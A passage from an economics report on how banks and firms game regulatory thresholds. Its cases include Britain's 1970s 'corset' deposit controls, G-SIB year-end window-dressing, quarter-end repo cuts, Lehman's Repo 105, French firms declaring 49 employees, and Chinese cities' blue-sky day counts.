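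If the bank pays 15 per cent interest on that last £10 million but can lend only £5 million of it, each pound it lends costs it 30 per cent. The cost is 20 per cent in the middle band and just under 16 per cent in the lowest. In the previous section's reporting model, the cost of each reported point, b, was the same at every level. Under the corset it was zero up to the allowed level and then rose in steps, so a bank far over that level had much more reason to hide a deposit than one just over it.

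### Where the business went

Banks lodged very little in supplementary deposits for most of the scheme. The deposits peaked at £6 million in the period that began in 1973 and at about £1 million in the one that began in 1976. In the last period they were £19 million in December 1979, but rose to £104 million in February 1980 and £456 million, from 47 banks, in July. The Bank's review attributes much of the low total to weak demand for credit and to a loophole in the definition of the indicator, although the small penalties made banks appear to be complying until the final months.

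The loophole involved the discount houses, dealers in short-term debt that the scheme did not cover. A bank could subtract its loans to a discount house from its indicator, provided they did not count towards its required reserves. Suppose a bank makes such a loan of £100 million and the house uses the money to buy £100 million of companies' bills (short-term promises to pay) from the bank. The bank's indicator falls by £100 million, although its cash is unchanged, no depositor has withdrawn money and no borrower has repaid. A bank with spare reserves could get the same reduction by relabelling a loan that it could recall from a house at any time as one that it could not.

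The banks needed spare reserve assets for these deals, and a discount house could hold assets of this sort worth no more than twenty times its capital and reserves. The ratio of these holdings to capital and reserves rose sharply after the December 1973 announcement. Between 1976 and 1977 the banks had room for many more deals but used little of it, because demand for loans was weak and few banks were near their limit under the controls. By the summer of 1979 the banks had run down their spare reserves and the houses were close to their ceiling. Few further deals were possible and borrowers still wanted loans, so the banks began to incur penalties under the controls.

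The deals also weakened the link between interest-bearing liabilities and sterling M3 (M3 without foreign currency deposits), as Goodhart's law predicts. From December 1976 the government published targets for sterling M3, and the Bank hoped that holding down interest-bearing liabilities would hold down sterling M3 too. But sterling M3 tended to grow faster than interest-bearing liabilities when the corset was on, and the gap tended to close when it was off. In its review, the Bank attributed most of the discrepancy to the discount-house deals.

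A better-known route used guaranteed bills. Instead of lending to a company, a bank could guarantee a bill that the company issued, and an investor could buy the bill instead of making a deposit at the bank. The company still got its money, and the investor held a claim backed by the bank that was about as safe and as easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. But the bank's promise to pay if the company didn't was not counted in the bank's liabilities or in sterling M3. Guaranteed bills held outside the banking system became known as the "bill leak".

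| Date | Corset | Guaranteed bills held outside banks |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1973 | off | £350 million |
| End of the first period, early 1975 | on | £500 million |
| Fourth quarter of 1976 | just reimposed | £320 million |
| Second quarter of 1977 | on | £430 million |
| First quarter of 1978 | off | £150 million |
| Third quarter of 1978 | on | £710 million |
| Second quarter of 1980 | on | nearly £2,700 million |
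| After abolition | off | under £500 million |

The timing is good evidence that the corset caused the leak, because the bills disappeared after June 1980 while ordinary bank lending rose sharply. Demand for credit can't explain that change, though it might explain some of the earlier increase in bills, since the authorities tended to impose the corset when demand was strong.

The evidence for the remaining responses is thinner.

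- Small banks were exempt if their interest-bearing liabilities were below £3 million, a limit that the Bank later raised to £5 million and then £10 million. From 1978 the exempt banks grew disproportionately fast, and banking groups apparently had some scope to move business into them.
- The indicator used balances on one "make-up day" each month, averaged over three months. Some smaller banks may have persuaded customers to borrow from the clearing banks over that day and come back afterwards, an early case of window-dressing. Averaging three dates that everyone knew in advance would not have stopped a customer from doing this every month.
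- Banks that expected the corset to return had a reason to raise their starting level. While it was off, between July 1977 and June 1978, interest-bearing liabilities grew by 21 per cent and sterling M3 by 14 per cent.
- After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British residents could freely hold sterling deposits at banks abroad and borrow from them. The Governor asked British banks not to book business offshore to escape the corset, but he had no such influence over foreign banks.

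Goodhart had expected deposit controls to be fairly safe from this build-up. He argued in 1973 that a bank that feared the return of a limit on deposits would hesitate to promise loans that it might later be unable to fund. The authorities soon had to plan for the opposite behaviour. In February 1978 Denzil Davies, a Treasury minister, warned in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1978) that the starting level for new controls might predate their announcement. The controls announced that June did base the starting level on earlier months. Backdating removes the reward for a last-minute rush, but a bank that expects controls within a year or so still has a reason to stay large.

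Offshore business alarmed the authorities mainly because any bank could in principle book all its excess deposits abroad. The Bank's review gives this as a reason for ending the scheme. The recorded amounts were fairly small. British residents other than banks increased their sterling borrowing and deposits abroad by about £0.6 billion after the controls were relaxed, and the total fell by only £0.2 billion in the quarter after the corset ended.

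Banks did not use every available way around the controls. They could have offered free services to customers who kept money in accounts that paid no interest, but the Bank of England found no sign of this on a large scale. They could also have taken deposits for more than two years, which were outside the indicator, but the Bank thought these cost too much to be worthwhile. This fits Slemrod's ranking of tax responses, in which people use the easiest methods first.

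### What happened when the corset came off

In the month to mid-July 1980, interest-bearing liabilities rose by about 14 per cent. Sterling M3 rose by 5 per cent that month, according to the Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1980), compared with a target of 7 to 11 per cent a year for the ten months to April. The bill leak shrank by £1,000 million while private deposits rose by £3,000 million, so returning bills could explain at most about a third of the new deposits. The rest was some mixture of business returning from unmeasured channels and new growth.

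The authorities could not tell how much of the recorded rise was true growth and how much was returning business. According to Hansard (1980), Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament in November that returning business might explain between 4 and 6 points of the 8 per cent rise over July and August. On those figures, true growth was between 2 and 4 per cent. In December he put the recorded annual rate for the seven months to September at 23.4 per cent and the underlying rate at around 19 per cent (Hansard, 1980).

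Sterling M3 understated monetary growth while the corset was in force and overstated it after abolition. The Bank of England (1980) conceded in its annual report that the corset had diverted so much lending from normal channels that the recorded rise in sterling M3 was significantly too low. According to Hansard, Lawson also thought that underlying growth in the first half of 1980 was probably higher than the recorded annual rate of 11.2 per cent. The authorities considered raising the target to allow for the returning business, but to be consistent they would also have had to correct the earlier figures for the business that had left. In the end they made no explicit adjustment.

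### The Bank's defence

The Bank of England argued in its 1982 review that the corset had achieved much of its original purpose, which was to stop banks from bidding so aggressively for wholesale deposits. In all three periods, the rates on those deposits fell relative to banks' lending rates and to the yields on other liquid assets. This reduced the opportunities for the merry-go-round, which was a real change in behaviour. However, the Bank admitted that each activation came with other measures, such as spending cuts or higher interest rates, and that no one can know what would have happened without the corset.

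It also argued that the bill leak had misled few people. Analysts could estimate it from published figures and routinely quoted an "adjusted" sterling M3 with the bills added back. From September 1979 the Bank itself published the numbers as part of a wider measure of liquidity. Analysts lose much less information from a leak they can measure than from a hidden one, but the adjusted figure still missed business that had moved offshore or into loans between companies.

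The authorities could have counted the bills under the corset, but the Bank thought this would make matters worse, because the guaranteed bill was a convenient "safety valve". If it had cost as much as a deposit, companies with spare cash might have lent directly to other companies, and large firms might have issued bills without a bank's guarantee and used the proceeds to extend credit to weaker suppliers. Some might have turned into "quasi-banks", whose lending would have been much harder to count. The Bank doubted that any definition of money could be complete enough to stop people inventing a close substitute. The authorities never tried counting the bills under the corset, so the Bank's prediction remains untested, but the banks' quick use of the discount houses makes it plausible.

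The review concluded that such controls work best when they are brief. Setting up a new market takes time and money, so a temporary control can work before alternatives develop. But repeatedly imposing and lifting a control encourages banks to expand before it starts, and the business that returns to them after it ends swells the statistics.

### Testing the Lucas critique on national statistics

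Economists who have looked systematically for evidence of the Lucas critique in national data have often failed to find it, although the British episode makes the critique look obviously important. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) classified the evidence in every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique.

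Economists usually test Lucas's claim by testing for "super exogeneity". They fit one equation to people's behaviour, such as their demand for money, and another to the policy variable people respond to, such as an interest rate. Then they look for dates when the policy equation broke down because the authorities had changed their rule. If Lucas is right, the behaviour equation should break down at about the same dates. If it holds steady, behaviour probably did not depend on the rule.

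Ericsson and Irons used British demand for narrow money to illustrate a failure of the Lucas critique. Their example is consistent with Hacche's test, in which the narrow-money equation held up tolerably well and the broad-money equations collapsed. A collapse alone would not prove Lucas right, either. An equation can break because people have changed how they respond to policy, or because it omitted a variable that mattered all along, such as the interest paid on deposits. An equation that includes that variable may survive. The meta-analysis *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) similarly found that apparent support for the critique in the wider literature vanished once doubtful models were discounted.

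A test may also find nothing because it is weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, built an artificial economy in which the critique was true and important by construction, and applied the super-exogeneity test to data from it. The test could not detect the critique in samples of realistic size.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that Lindé's artificial economy did not behave much like a real one. He simulated an estimated model of the American economy in which people look ahead, and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as it had changed in practice. Equations fitted to past behaviour stayed surprisingly stable. Rudebusch explained that how far a coefficient shifts depends on how much the rule changes and how sensitive the coefficient is to the rule, and both were modest. By the same reasoning, the effects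 could be much larger in Britain. The American changes adjusted how the central bank moved one interest rate, whereas the 1971 reform ended two systems of control at once, and the corset could double the cost of funds on a bank's last few deposits.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a different weakness in the tests. Standard versions assume that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the policy change. But a policy change can also shrink these errors by making the economy calmer, as may have happened in the United States in the early 1980s, and a test that ignores this will often miss a real shift in the coefficients. After allowing for it, they found that the critique held in American data.

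The dispute is still open. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) presents these opposing results along with an interpretation from McLeay and Tenreyro that doesn't rely on a stability test. A central bank that successfully offsets swings in demand removes from the data most of the movements that would reveal how inflation responds to demand. The estimated relationship between inflation and unemployment then flattens even if firms set prices exactly as before. On this interpretation, the decades-long flattening of the Phillips curve is itself an example of what the critique describes.

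## Bank balance sheets around reporting dates

The statistics on the corset were mostly national totals, so researchers could see that business had left the measured channels, but seldom which banks had moved it. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors have collected detailed quarterly figures from individual banks, and some of their rules depend on the figures for a single date. Researchers can therefore compare what a bank reports for that date with what it reports three months before and after, and compare banks that would gain from a low figure with banks that wouldn't.

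Much of this research concerns global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could threaten the world's financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors set international standards, scores the largest banks every year. Banks with high scores must fund more of their business with shareholders' money.

### The G-SIB score

A bank's score is roughly its average share of the business done by the world's large banks. The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) lists 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of about 75 large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 1 per cent of the total scores 100 points. It then averages the indicators within each category, averages the five categories and rounds the result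 to the nearest point.

The instructions include an example with invented figures. The table below adapts it by setting the bank's cross-border claims and liabilities at €620 billion each, which brings the bank's score close to a boundary.

| Category | What the indicators count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities issued | 208.3 |
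| Substitutability | Payments, assets in custody, underwriting, trading volume | 500 (a cap; 868.3 without it) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, trading securities, assets valued without market data | 391.7 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims, liabilities | 310 |
| Average | | 332 |

A bank that scores below 130 normally has no surcharge. At 130 it must hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for their riskiness. The surcharge rises to 1.5 per cent at 230, 2 per cent at 330, 2.5 per cent at 430 and 3.5 per cent at 530. The Committee calls each of these 100-point ranges a bucket. Banks do change buckets: in the November 2026 assessment, according to Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, the French bank's surcharge rose to 2 per cent and the Japanese bank's fell to 1 per cent. (Neither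 move is evidence of gaming.)

The example bank's 332 points give it a surcharge of 2 per cent. If its risk-weighted assets are €700 billion, dropping one bucket would free €3.5 billion of capital. If shareholders' money costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, this would save €175 million a year.

To drop a bucket, the bank needs a score that rounds to 329, so it must lose just over 2.5 points. It could do this by cutting only its over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that two parties agree directly instead of on an exchange. The indicator for these derivatives counts their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments. The bank has €30 trillion of the sample's €800 trillion, and the indicator makes up one fifteenth of the score, so a cut of a little over €3.1 trillion, about 10 per cent, would be enough. The notional amount is far larger than the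 money at risk, and two parties with offsetting contracts can cancel both without much effect on either's position. The bank could get the same result by cutting its total exposures by a little over €102 billion, or about 5 per cent.

The cut can be temporary for ten of the indicators, because they are measured only on the last day of the bank's financial year. Payments, underwriting and trading volume are totals for the whole year.

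As with Marlow, the incentive to contract is strongest just above the line. But a bank expecting 325 points, just below the line, might also contract as insurance, because its score depends partly on exchange rates and on what other banks report, so it can't know the score in advance. If contractions elsewhere reduced every sample total by 2 per cent, the bank would end up with about 332 points without having changed its business.

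### Seventy banks before and after the surcharge

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used confidential supervisory data to test whether the surcharge causes year-end contractions. The quarterly data run from the start of 2010 to the middle of 2022 and cover 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks held about 97 per cent of the world's over-the-counter derivatives by notional amount. Banks first had to meet the surcharge in 2016, so the data include several years without it, though the figures for euro-area banks begin only in 2014.

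The study measured each bank's year-end dip by adding the fall from the third quarter to the fourth and the rise from the fourth quarter to the next first quarter, then dividing the sum by the average of the third and first quarters. As printed, this formula gives twice the ordinary percentage fall. If a bank reports 100, 90 and 100 in those three quarters, it has contracted by 10 per cent, but its dip on this measure is 20 per cent.

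Most banks reported fewer derivatives at year-end than in the neighbouring quarters. Banks that expected to be just below a bucket boundary reported the sharpest dips, and those that expected to be just above one reported smaller dips. The simple incentive to get into a lower bucket would imply the reverse. Naylor and colleagues suggest that banks just above a boundary may have given up trying to get below it. Supervisors can override the score and put a bank back in the higher bucket, and the criteria for moving a bank down are stricter than those for moving it up.

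Another reason may be that the measure of a bank's expected position starts from its previous official score, which already reflects any contraction at the previous year-end. A bank with an official score of 325 may have spent most of the year at 335. It would then be among the banks that gain most from contracting, but would appear below the line because it contracts every December. This is an inference, but it fits the threshold model, in which firms slightly above a line report figures slightly below it.

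For their main test, Naylor and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group exposed to a rule with the change in a less exposed group. The exposed group consisted of 15 banks whose scores were usually within 40 points below a boundary. The comparison group was the other 55, which were usually above a boundary or far from one. (American banks face a stricter version of the score, so for them the distance is to the American boundaries.)

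Before 2016 the average dip was about 5 per cent in both groups. It then stayed about the same in the comparison group, but among the just-below banks it grew to more than 20 per cent in 2019 and was still nearly 15 per cent in 2020 and 2021. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the framework added 8 percentage points to the dip of a just-below bank, after controlling for size, capital, business model, country and whether the G-SIB surcharge was the bank's binding requirement.

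Those 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, and 8 per cent of that is €28 trillion. Naylor and colleagues therefore attribute a yearly contraction of about €30 trillion to the framework. This is about 5 per cent of the global total and half of the observed dip. If the comparison banks had taken over the missing business, their own dips would have shrunk after 2016. Those dips did not shrink, so the contraction was probably a real fall in the total.

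The existence of the effect is more certain than its size in euros. If Naylor and colleagues applied their formula as printed, 8 points correspond to an ordinary fall of 4 per cent, or about €14 trillion. Three simpler measures in their appendix, which compare the year-end only with earlier quarters, give 6, 6 and 8 points. These imply amounts of €21 trillion to €28 trillion, or 3 to 4 per cent of the global total. A shorter account of the study by Naylor, Corrias and Welz gives a range of 3 to 5 per cent. The estimate that the framework accounts for half the dip is more reliable, because any doubling by the formula would affect the whole dip and the framework's part equally.

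### The assumption behind the estimate

The estimate assumes that the dips in the two groups would have continued to move together without the surcharge. Nobody can observe that, but the assumption is consistent with the data from 2011 to 2015, when the difference between the groups was never statistically significant. The difference was significant in 2017, 2018 and 2019.

Naylor and colleagues also say that any rival cause would have to produce year-end contractions, affect only the just-below banks, and begin when the framework did. Many things reduce activity in December, and regulators introduced several other bank rules at around the same time, but it is harder to think of one that would affect banks with scores of about 310 and not those with scores of about 370.

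The result held in most of the variations they tried.

| Banks counted as close to a boundary | Sample | Extra dip (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 points below | All 70 banks | 8 |
| Up to 40 points below | 43 banks with assets above €400 billion | 6 |
| Up to 40 points below | 23 banks with assets above €800 billion | 11 |
| Up to 30 points below | All 70 banks | 12 |
| From 25 below to 5 above | All 70 banks | 8 |
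| Up to 25 on either side | All 70 banks | 4 (not significant) |
| From 20 below to 15 above | All 70 banks | 0 |

The effect disappears when the exposed group includes many banks above the line. This agrees with the raw data, in which those banks contracted less. But Naylor and colleagues chose the 40-point band after seeing where the sharpest dips were, so it is less surprising that banks in the band contracted more. The similar behaviour of the two groups before 2016 is stronger evidence, because the choice of band did nothing to guarantee it.

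The just-below banks were also larger, with average assets of about €1.6 trillion against €0.7 trillion for the comparison banks, and they held more than four times as many derivatives. Restricting the sample to the largest banks makes the groups more comparable, and the effect remains, though only nine just-below banks are above €800 billion.

Cause and effect might also run the other way. A bank that contracts for an unrelated reason lowers its score, which could put it just below a boundary. In the worked example, a 10 per cent cut in derivatives moved the score by only about 2.5 points, and the band is 40 points wide, so derivatives alone probably can't account for much of the pattern. A bank that shrinks many indicators at once could lower its score further.

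The difference between the groups was smaller in 2020 and 2021, at about 5 points, and no longer significant. Some of this decline may be due to the method, which keeps each bank in the same group throughout. In 2019, 14 banks in the sample were just below a boundary, but in 2021 only seven were. When many banks in a group no longer have the incentive, the group's average response is weaker.

### Holidays and other rules

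Some of the December dip would happen without any regulation, because business is slow over the holidays and clients have their own reasons to tidy up their accounts. Banks also have several other reasons to look small at year-end, since bank levies, contributions to the European Union's fund for winding up failed banks, stress tests and liquidity rules have all used figures from that date.

These forces probably explain much of the 5 per cent dip that both groups showed before 2016, and about half of the dip since then. They could explain the rest of the later dip only if they began to affect the just-below banks more strongly around 2016. Not every year-end in the sample falls at Christmas, because Naylor and colleagues used each bank's own financial year, and Japanese and Canadian banks close their books on other dates.

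Domestic surcharges provide another test. Many countries impose their own surcharge on nationally important banks, and a bank subject to both has to meet only the higher one. If the domestic surcharge is higher, a lower G-SIB score doesn't reduce the bank's capital requirement. In the raw data, such banks contracted less on average than those bound by the G-SIB surcharge. The regressions only partly support this. Being bound by the G-SIB surcharge added 2 points to the dip in the full sample, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 9 or 10 points among the larger banks.

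Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, estimated scores from quarterly data for 18 large banks in the euro area's banking union. Designated G-SIBs had larger distortions in points than the other banks, but similar distortions as a percentage of their scores. Most of these other banks had no surcharge to reduce. A few might have feared crossing 130 points, but the similarity suggests that the surcharge is only one of several motives.

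### Banks in the wrong bucket

A December dip makes a bank's score too low whether it comes from gaming or a seasonal slowdown, so the cause hardly matters to a supervisor. Torstensson and Welz report that earlier studies estimated the reduction at 6 to 20 points. In their own estimates, scores based on the first three quarters of the year exceeded official scores by an average of 4 points across all 18 banks and 7 points across the eight G-SIBs. The largest gap was 38 points.

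These gaps may be somewhat too wide. Torstensson and Welz had no quarterly figures for banks elsewhere, so they adjusted the sample totals only for the European banks. If American banks also shrink in December, the true mid-year totals are larger than the ones they used, and European banks' shares are smaller.

The buckets are 100 points wide, so if true scores were spread evenly across them, a gap of 7 points would put about 7 banks in 100 in too low a bucket, and a gap of 38 points would misplace about 38. The average distortion is therefore a poor guide to how often the surcharge is wrong, which depends on which banks have the large gaps and how close they are to a boundary.

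Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik (2023) compared the official scores of banks in the European Union with scores estimated for the neighbouring quarters. According to Naylor and colleagues, this comparison showed that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 than they would otherwise have had. Three of these escaped designation as G-SIBs altogether. Behn and colleagues (2022) found similar distortions among European banks, as did Berry, Khan and Rezende (2021) among American ones.

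Garcia et al. and Berry et al. also found that G-SIBs contracted more than other banks, and that the difference had grown since 2016. This comparison is weaker than one based on distance from a boundary, because G-SIBs run different businesses from smaller banks and face additional rules. Garcia et al. and Behn et al. did find larger contractions among banks close to a boundary, but they had too few banks and years to draw a firm conclusion.

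A bank's score depends on its share of the sample totals, so when one bank reports less, every other bank's share rises. Window-dressing therefore raises the scores of banks that don't engage in it, according to the Basel Committee's consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (2024). Banks that mostly take deposits and make ordinary loans are especially exposed, because they can't shrink for a few days as easily as a trading bank can. Torstensson and Welz point out that this gives each bank a defensive reason to window-dress too. Supervisors can move an individual bank to a different bucket, but this doesn't correct the sample totals, so the other banks' scores are still wrong. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address the problem.

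### Repos at the end of the quarter

Repos should be the easiest item to manage. In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day, so it can reduce its outstanding repos by not renewing the previous day's deals. Repos also count towards several G-SIB indicators. Torstensson and Welz found that outstanding repos at 22 large banks in the banking union fell by up to 25 per cent, or €325 billion, at year-end. The same banks' derivatives fell by at most about 16 per cent at year-end, and their total exposures by at most 5.9 per cent.

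Naylor and colleagues found weaker evidence that the G-SIB framework causes the dip in repos. They estimate a large effect, 13 percentage points, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and not even at that level when they restrict the sample to larger banks. In the raw data, the comparison banks cut their repos more than the banks just below a threshold did. Naylor and colleagues suggest that cutting repos costs so little that many banks do it whatever their score, and that quarterly data are too coarse to show the differences.

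Banks also have a reason to cut repos at the end of March, June and September. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for risk, so even a safe overnight loan counts in full. Some jurisdictions calculate the ratio from positions on the last day of the quarter and others from an average of daily positions.

Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2023) examined individual repo transactions day by day and, according to Naylor and colleagues, found that repo volumes at EU banks fell by about 12.5 per cent in the last few days of a quarter and by 25 per cent at year-end. According to Torstensson and Welz, the banks began to cut back two or three days before the end of an ordinary quarter and six or seven days before the end of the year. Volumes took more than seven days to recover after a quarter-end and more than ten after a year-end. Naylor and colleagues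 also report a finding from Munyan's *Regulatory arbitrage in repo markets* (2017) that banks from outside the United States withdrew an average of $170 billion from the American repo market at quarter-ends.

Such dips could also occur because clients want fewer repos on those dates. Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren avoided this problem by comparing banks under different rules. EU banks could use quarter-end positions for the leverage ratio, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to average their daily positions. If a bank cuts its repos by €90 billion on the last day of a 90-day quarter, its reported figure falls by the full €90 billion under quarter-end reporting but by only €1 billion under daily averaging. Naylor and colleagues describe strong evidence from this study that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others did. A general fall in client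 demand at quarter-end can't explain the difference, since it would have affected both groups, but demand from EU banks' clients might have fallen more.

Bassi and colleagues tested the effect of the G-SIB score more directly by comparing repos of different lengths. A one-week repo agreed on 29 December is still on the balance sheet on 31 December, whereas an overnight repo agreed that day has matured. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a boundary cut the repos that would count towards their score but maintained the others. G-SIBs further from a boundary maintained both. Holidays should reduce a bank's overnight and one-week business alike, so the difference is hard to explain except as a response to the reporting date. However, the sample had only three banks close to a boundary and three further away, and no data from before the surcharge.

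### Costs for other market users

Unlike a false entry in a return, a contraction in repos affects the bank's counterparties as well as the supervisor. When banks stop accepting cash for a few days, money market funds with cash to lend overnight compete for the remaining borrowers and have to accept a lower rate. Torstensson and Welz report that average repo rates in the euro area fall by 1.5 to 2 percentage points at year-end, with a smaller but noticeable fall at quarter-end. A fund that lends €100 million over four days at a rate 2 points lower earns about €22,000 less.

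The effects spread beyond repos. According to Naylor and colleagues, Munyan found that the quarter-end contraction affected bond markets, money market funds and market liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price). They also warn that the contractions could interfere with monetary policy, which depends on short-term interest rates, and could amplify any shock that struck on a reporting date. On such a date, the banks that normally supply funding would already have withdrawn.

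### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Statistics can show that banks shrink their balance sheets when doing so benefits them, but not whether they intend to. Documents from Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, record intent. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the failure, described a device called Repo 105 in his March 2010 report.

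In an ordinary repo, the bank keeps the security on its balance sheet and records the cash it receives as a debt. Under Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 per cent of the cash, and used the larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. If it gave up bonds worth $105 million for $100 million in cash, the bonds left the balance sheet and Lehman recorded a $5 million asset for its right to buy them back. It then used the cash to repay other debts, which lowered its reported assets and debts by $100 million each. A few days after the quarter ended, it borrowed again to buy back the bonds.

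At the end of the second quarter of 2008, Lehman removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way. This lowered its reported net leverage, its own measure of assets relative to equity, from 13.9 to 12.1. It didn't tell investors about the practice.

Valukas found that Lehman could have raised the same cash more cheaply through ordinary repos, often from the same counterparties, so a need for funding doesn't explain why it used these deals. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would confirm the deals were true sales, so it relied on a London firm's opinion under English law and passed the securities through its London subsidiary. Its global financial controller told Valukas that the deals had no substance and that their only purpose was to reduce the balance sheet.

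In Repo 105, Lehman combined timing with reclassification and relocation, whereas a bank that lets its repos expire in December actually has fewer of them on the reporting date. Lehman was also trying to reassure investors and credit rating agencies, not to stay below a regulator's threshold. Its records are good evidence that senior staff at a large bank would pay extra to improve a quarter-end figure, but they are not evidence of the motives of the banks in the G-SIB studies.

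## Bunching at thresholds and checks against independent measurements

The studies of bank balance sheets compared what the same banks reported on different dates. Researchers can also count how many firms report values on each side of a threshold on a single date. The threshold model predicts that many firms will report values just under the threshold and few or none just above it, so the count can show that a rule changed the reported numbers. If someone outside the firm has measured the same thing, comparing the two figures can help show whether the firm's report is true.

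### Counting firms near a line

In a bunching study, the researcher sorts firms into narrow bins by reported size and counts the firms in each bin. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold and extends it across the bins near the threshold to estimate what firms would have reported without the rule. Suppose the curve predicts 40 lenders with loans between £9.9 billion and £10 billion, just below the threshold, and 38 in the next bin up, but the reported counts are 62 and 16. The excess mass is 22 lenders below the threshold, and 22 are missing above it. For a given curve, a larger excess means that firms are more sensitive to the rule.

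The estimate depends on a curve showing what the distribution would be without the rule, which nobody can observe. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) gives an example where the usual method gets both the excess mass and the underlying distribution wrong, even though its curve fits the data perfectly. A rule can also affect firms far above the threshold. If every worker costs more in a firm above the threshold, large firms hire fewer people, so a curve fitted to those firms doesn't describe a world without the rule. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) advises against one common procedure because it assumes that the distribution returns to normal somewhere above the threshold. Firms may also miss the exact value they aim for, which spreads the excess over a range, and the researcher has to decide where that range ends.

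Even a perfect estimate of the excess does not show how the firms ended up below the threshold. They may have stopped growing, moved some of their business elsewhere or filed a false number.

### French firms with 49 employees

French employers that reach 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and share profits with their staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, looked for the effect of this threshold in tax returns from 1995 to 2007, in which firms state their average headcount over four dates in the year. They focused mainly on about 200,000 manufacturers.

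The number of firms of each size usually follows a power law, so a 1 per cent increase in size goes with the same percentage fall in the number of firms at any size. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. The French line has a bulge from about 46 to 49 employees and a valley from 50 to about 58, then continues at the same slope but lower. Garicano and colleagues attributed the bulge to firms that stay small to avoid the duties, and the lower line to larger firms that employ fewer people because each one costs more.

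They estimated from the size of the drop that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Allowing for only partial adjustment of French wages, they put the total loss at about 3.4 per cent of GDP. The tax estimate depends heavily on how quickly returns are assumed to diminish as a firm grows, and ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent across the values they tried.

The main objection is that the headcounts are wrong. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated them for 2002 to 2015 from social security records, for which employers report each employee individually from their payroll software. They used the same definition of headcount as the tax return, and the peak at 49 employees disappeared.

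Many firms get their headcount slightly wrong even when they have nothing to gain. Well away from the threshold, about half declare fewer employees than the payroll records show. Near 50 employees, the share rises to about 70 per cent. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumps among firms with 50 employees, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on, so that each of these firms declares 49. Smaller peaks persist among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold. If the payroll records were just a noisy version of the truth, there would be similar peaks of over-reporting just below the threshold, and there are none.

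Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting but doubted that it mattered much. They argued that workers are hard to hide and that an employer who lies to the authorities risks heavy fines and prison. They also noted that firms just below the threshold invest more per worker, as they would if they were replacing staff with machines. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a firm with 51 employees that declares 49 will show 4 per cent more investment per declared worker without having bought anything. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither paper tests it.

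Askenazy and colleagues reply that the tax authorities generally neither use the declared headcount to calculate tax nor check it, and that in practice nobody is penalised for getting it wrong. Declaring 49 still helps the employer. By law, the duty to have a works council depends on a full-time-equivalent count, which staff and unions can't calculate because they have no access to the payroll details. But they can see the headcount that firms file with the commercial courts, which is usually the same as the one on the tax return. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared figure reaches 50, but not when the payroll figure reaches 50.

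The threshold may still have some real effect on hiring. Garicano and colleagues got similar estimates from payroll data, because their method relies more on the reduced number of firms above the threshold than on the spike at 49. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, a note for the French government's policy institute, compared the sources again. In 2018, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees on their tax returns and only 537 declared 50, while the social security data had no such break. But from 2015 to 2022, those data contained an average of about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a straight line predicts. Mikayelyan and colleagues think the threshold may modestly discourage growth in firms with as few as 30 employees. They found no sign near the threshold of firms splitting into subsidiaries, replacing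 workers with machines or using trainees, who don't count towards the total.

The spike at 49 is therefore mostly gaming. The evidence that the rule caused a real loss of jobs depends on how straight the line would have been without it.

### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

A French firm can choose to employ exactly 49 people, so a sharp break at 50 employees doesn't by itself prove false reporting. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) bases a test for false reporting on the fact that a city can't control its air quality so precisely.

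From 2001 to 2010, China's central government counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. It used the annual count, based on data the cities reported themselves, to assess city officials. Under the scoring rules of 2006 to 2010, a city earned all 20 points for air quality if more than 85 per cent of its days qualified and none if fewer than 30 per cent did. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point.

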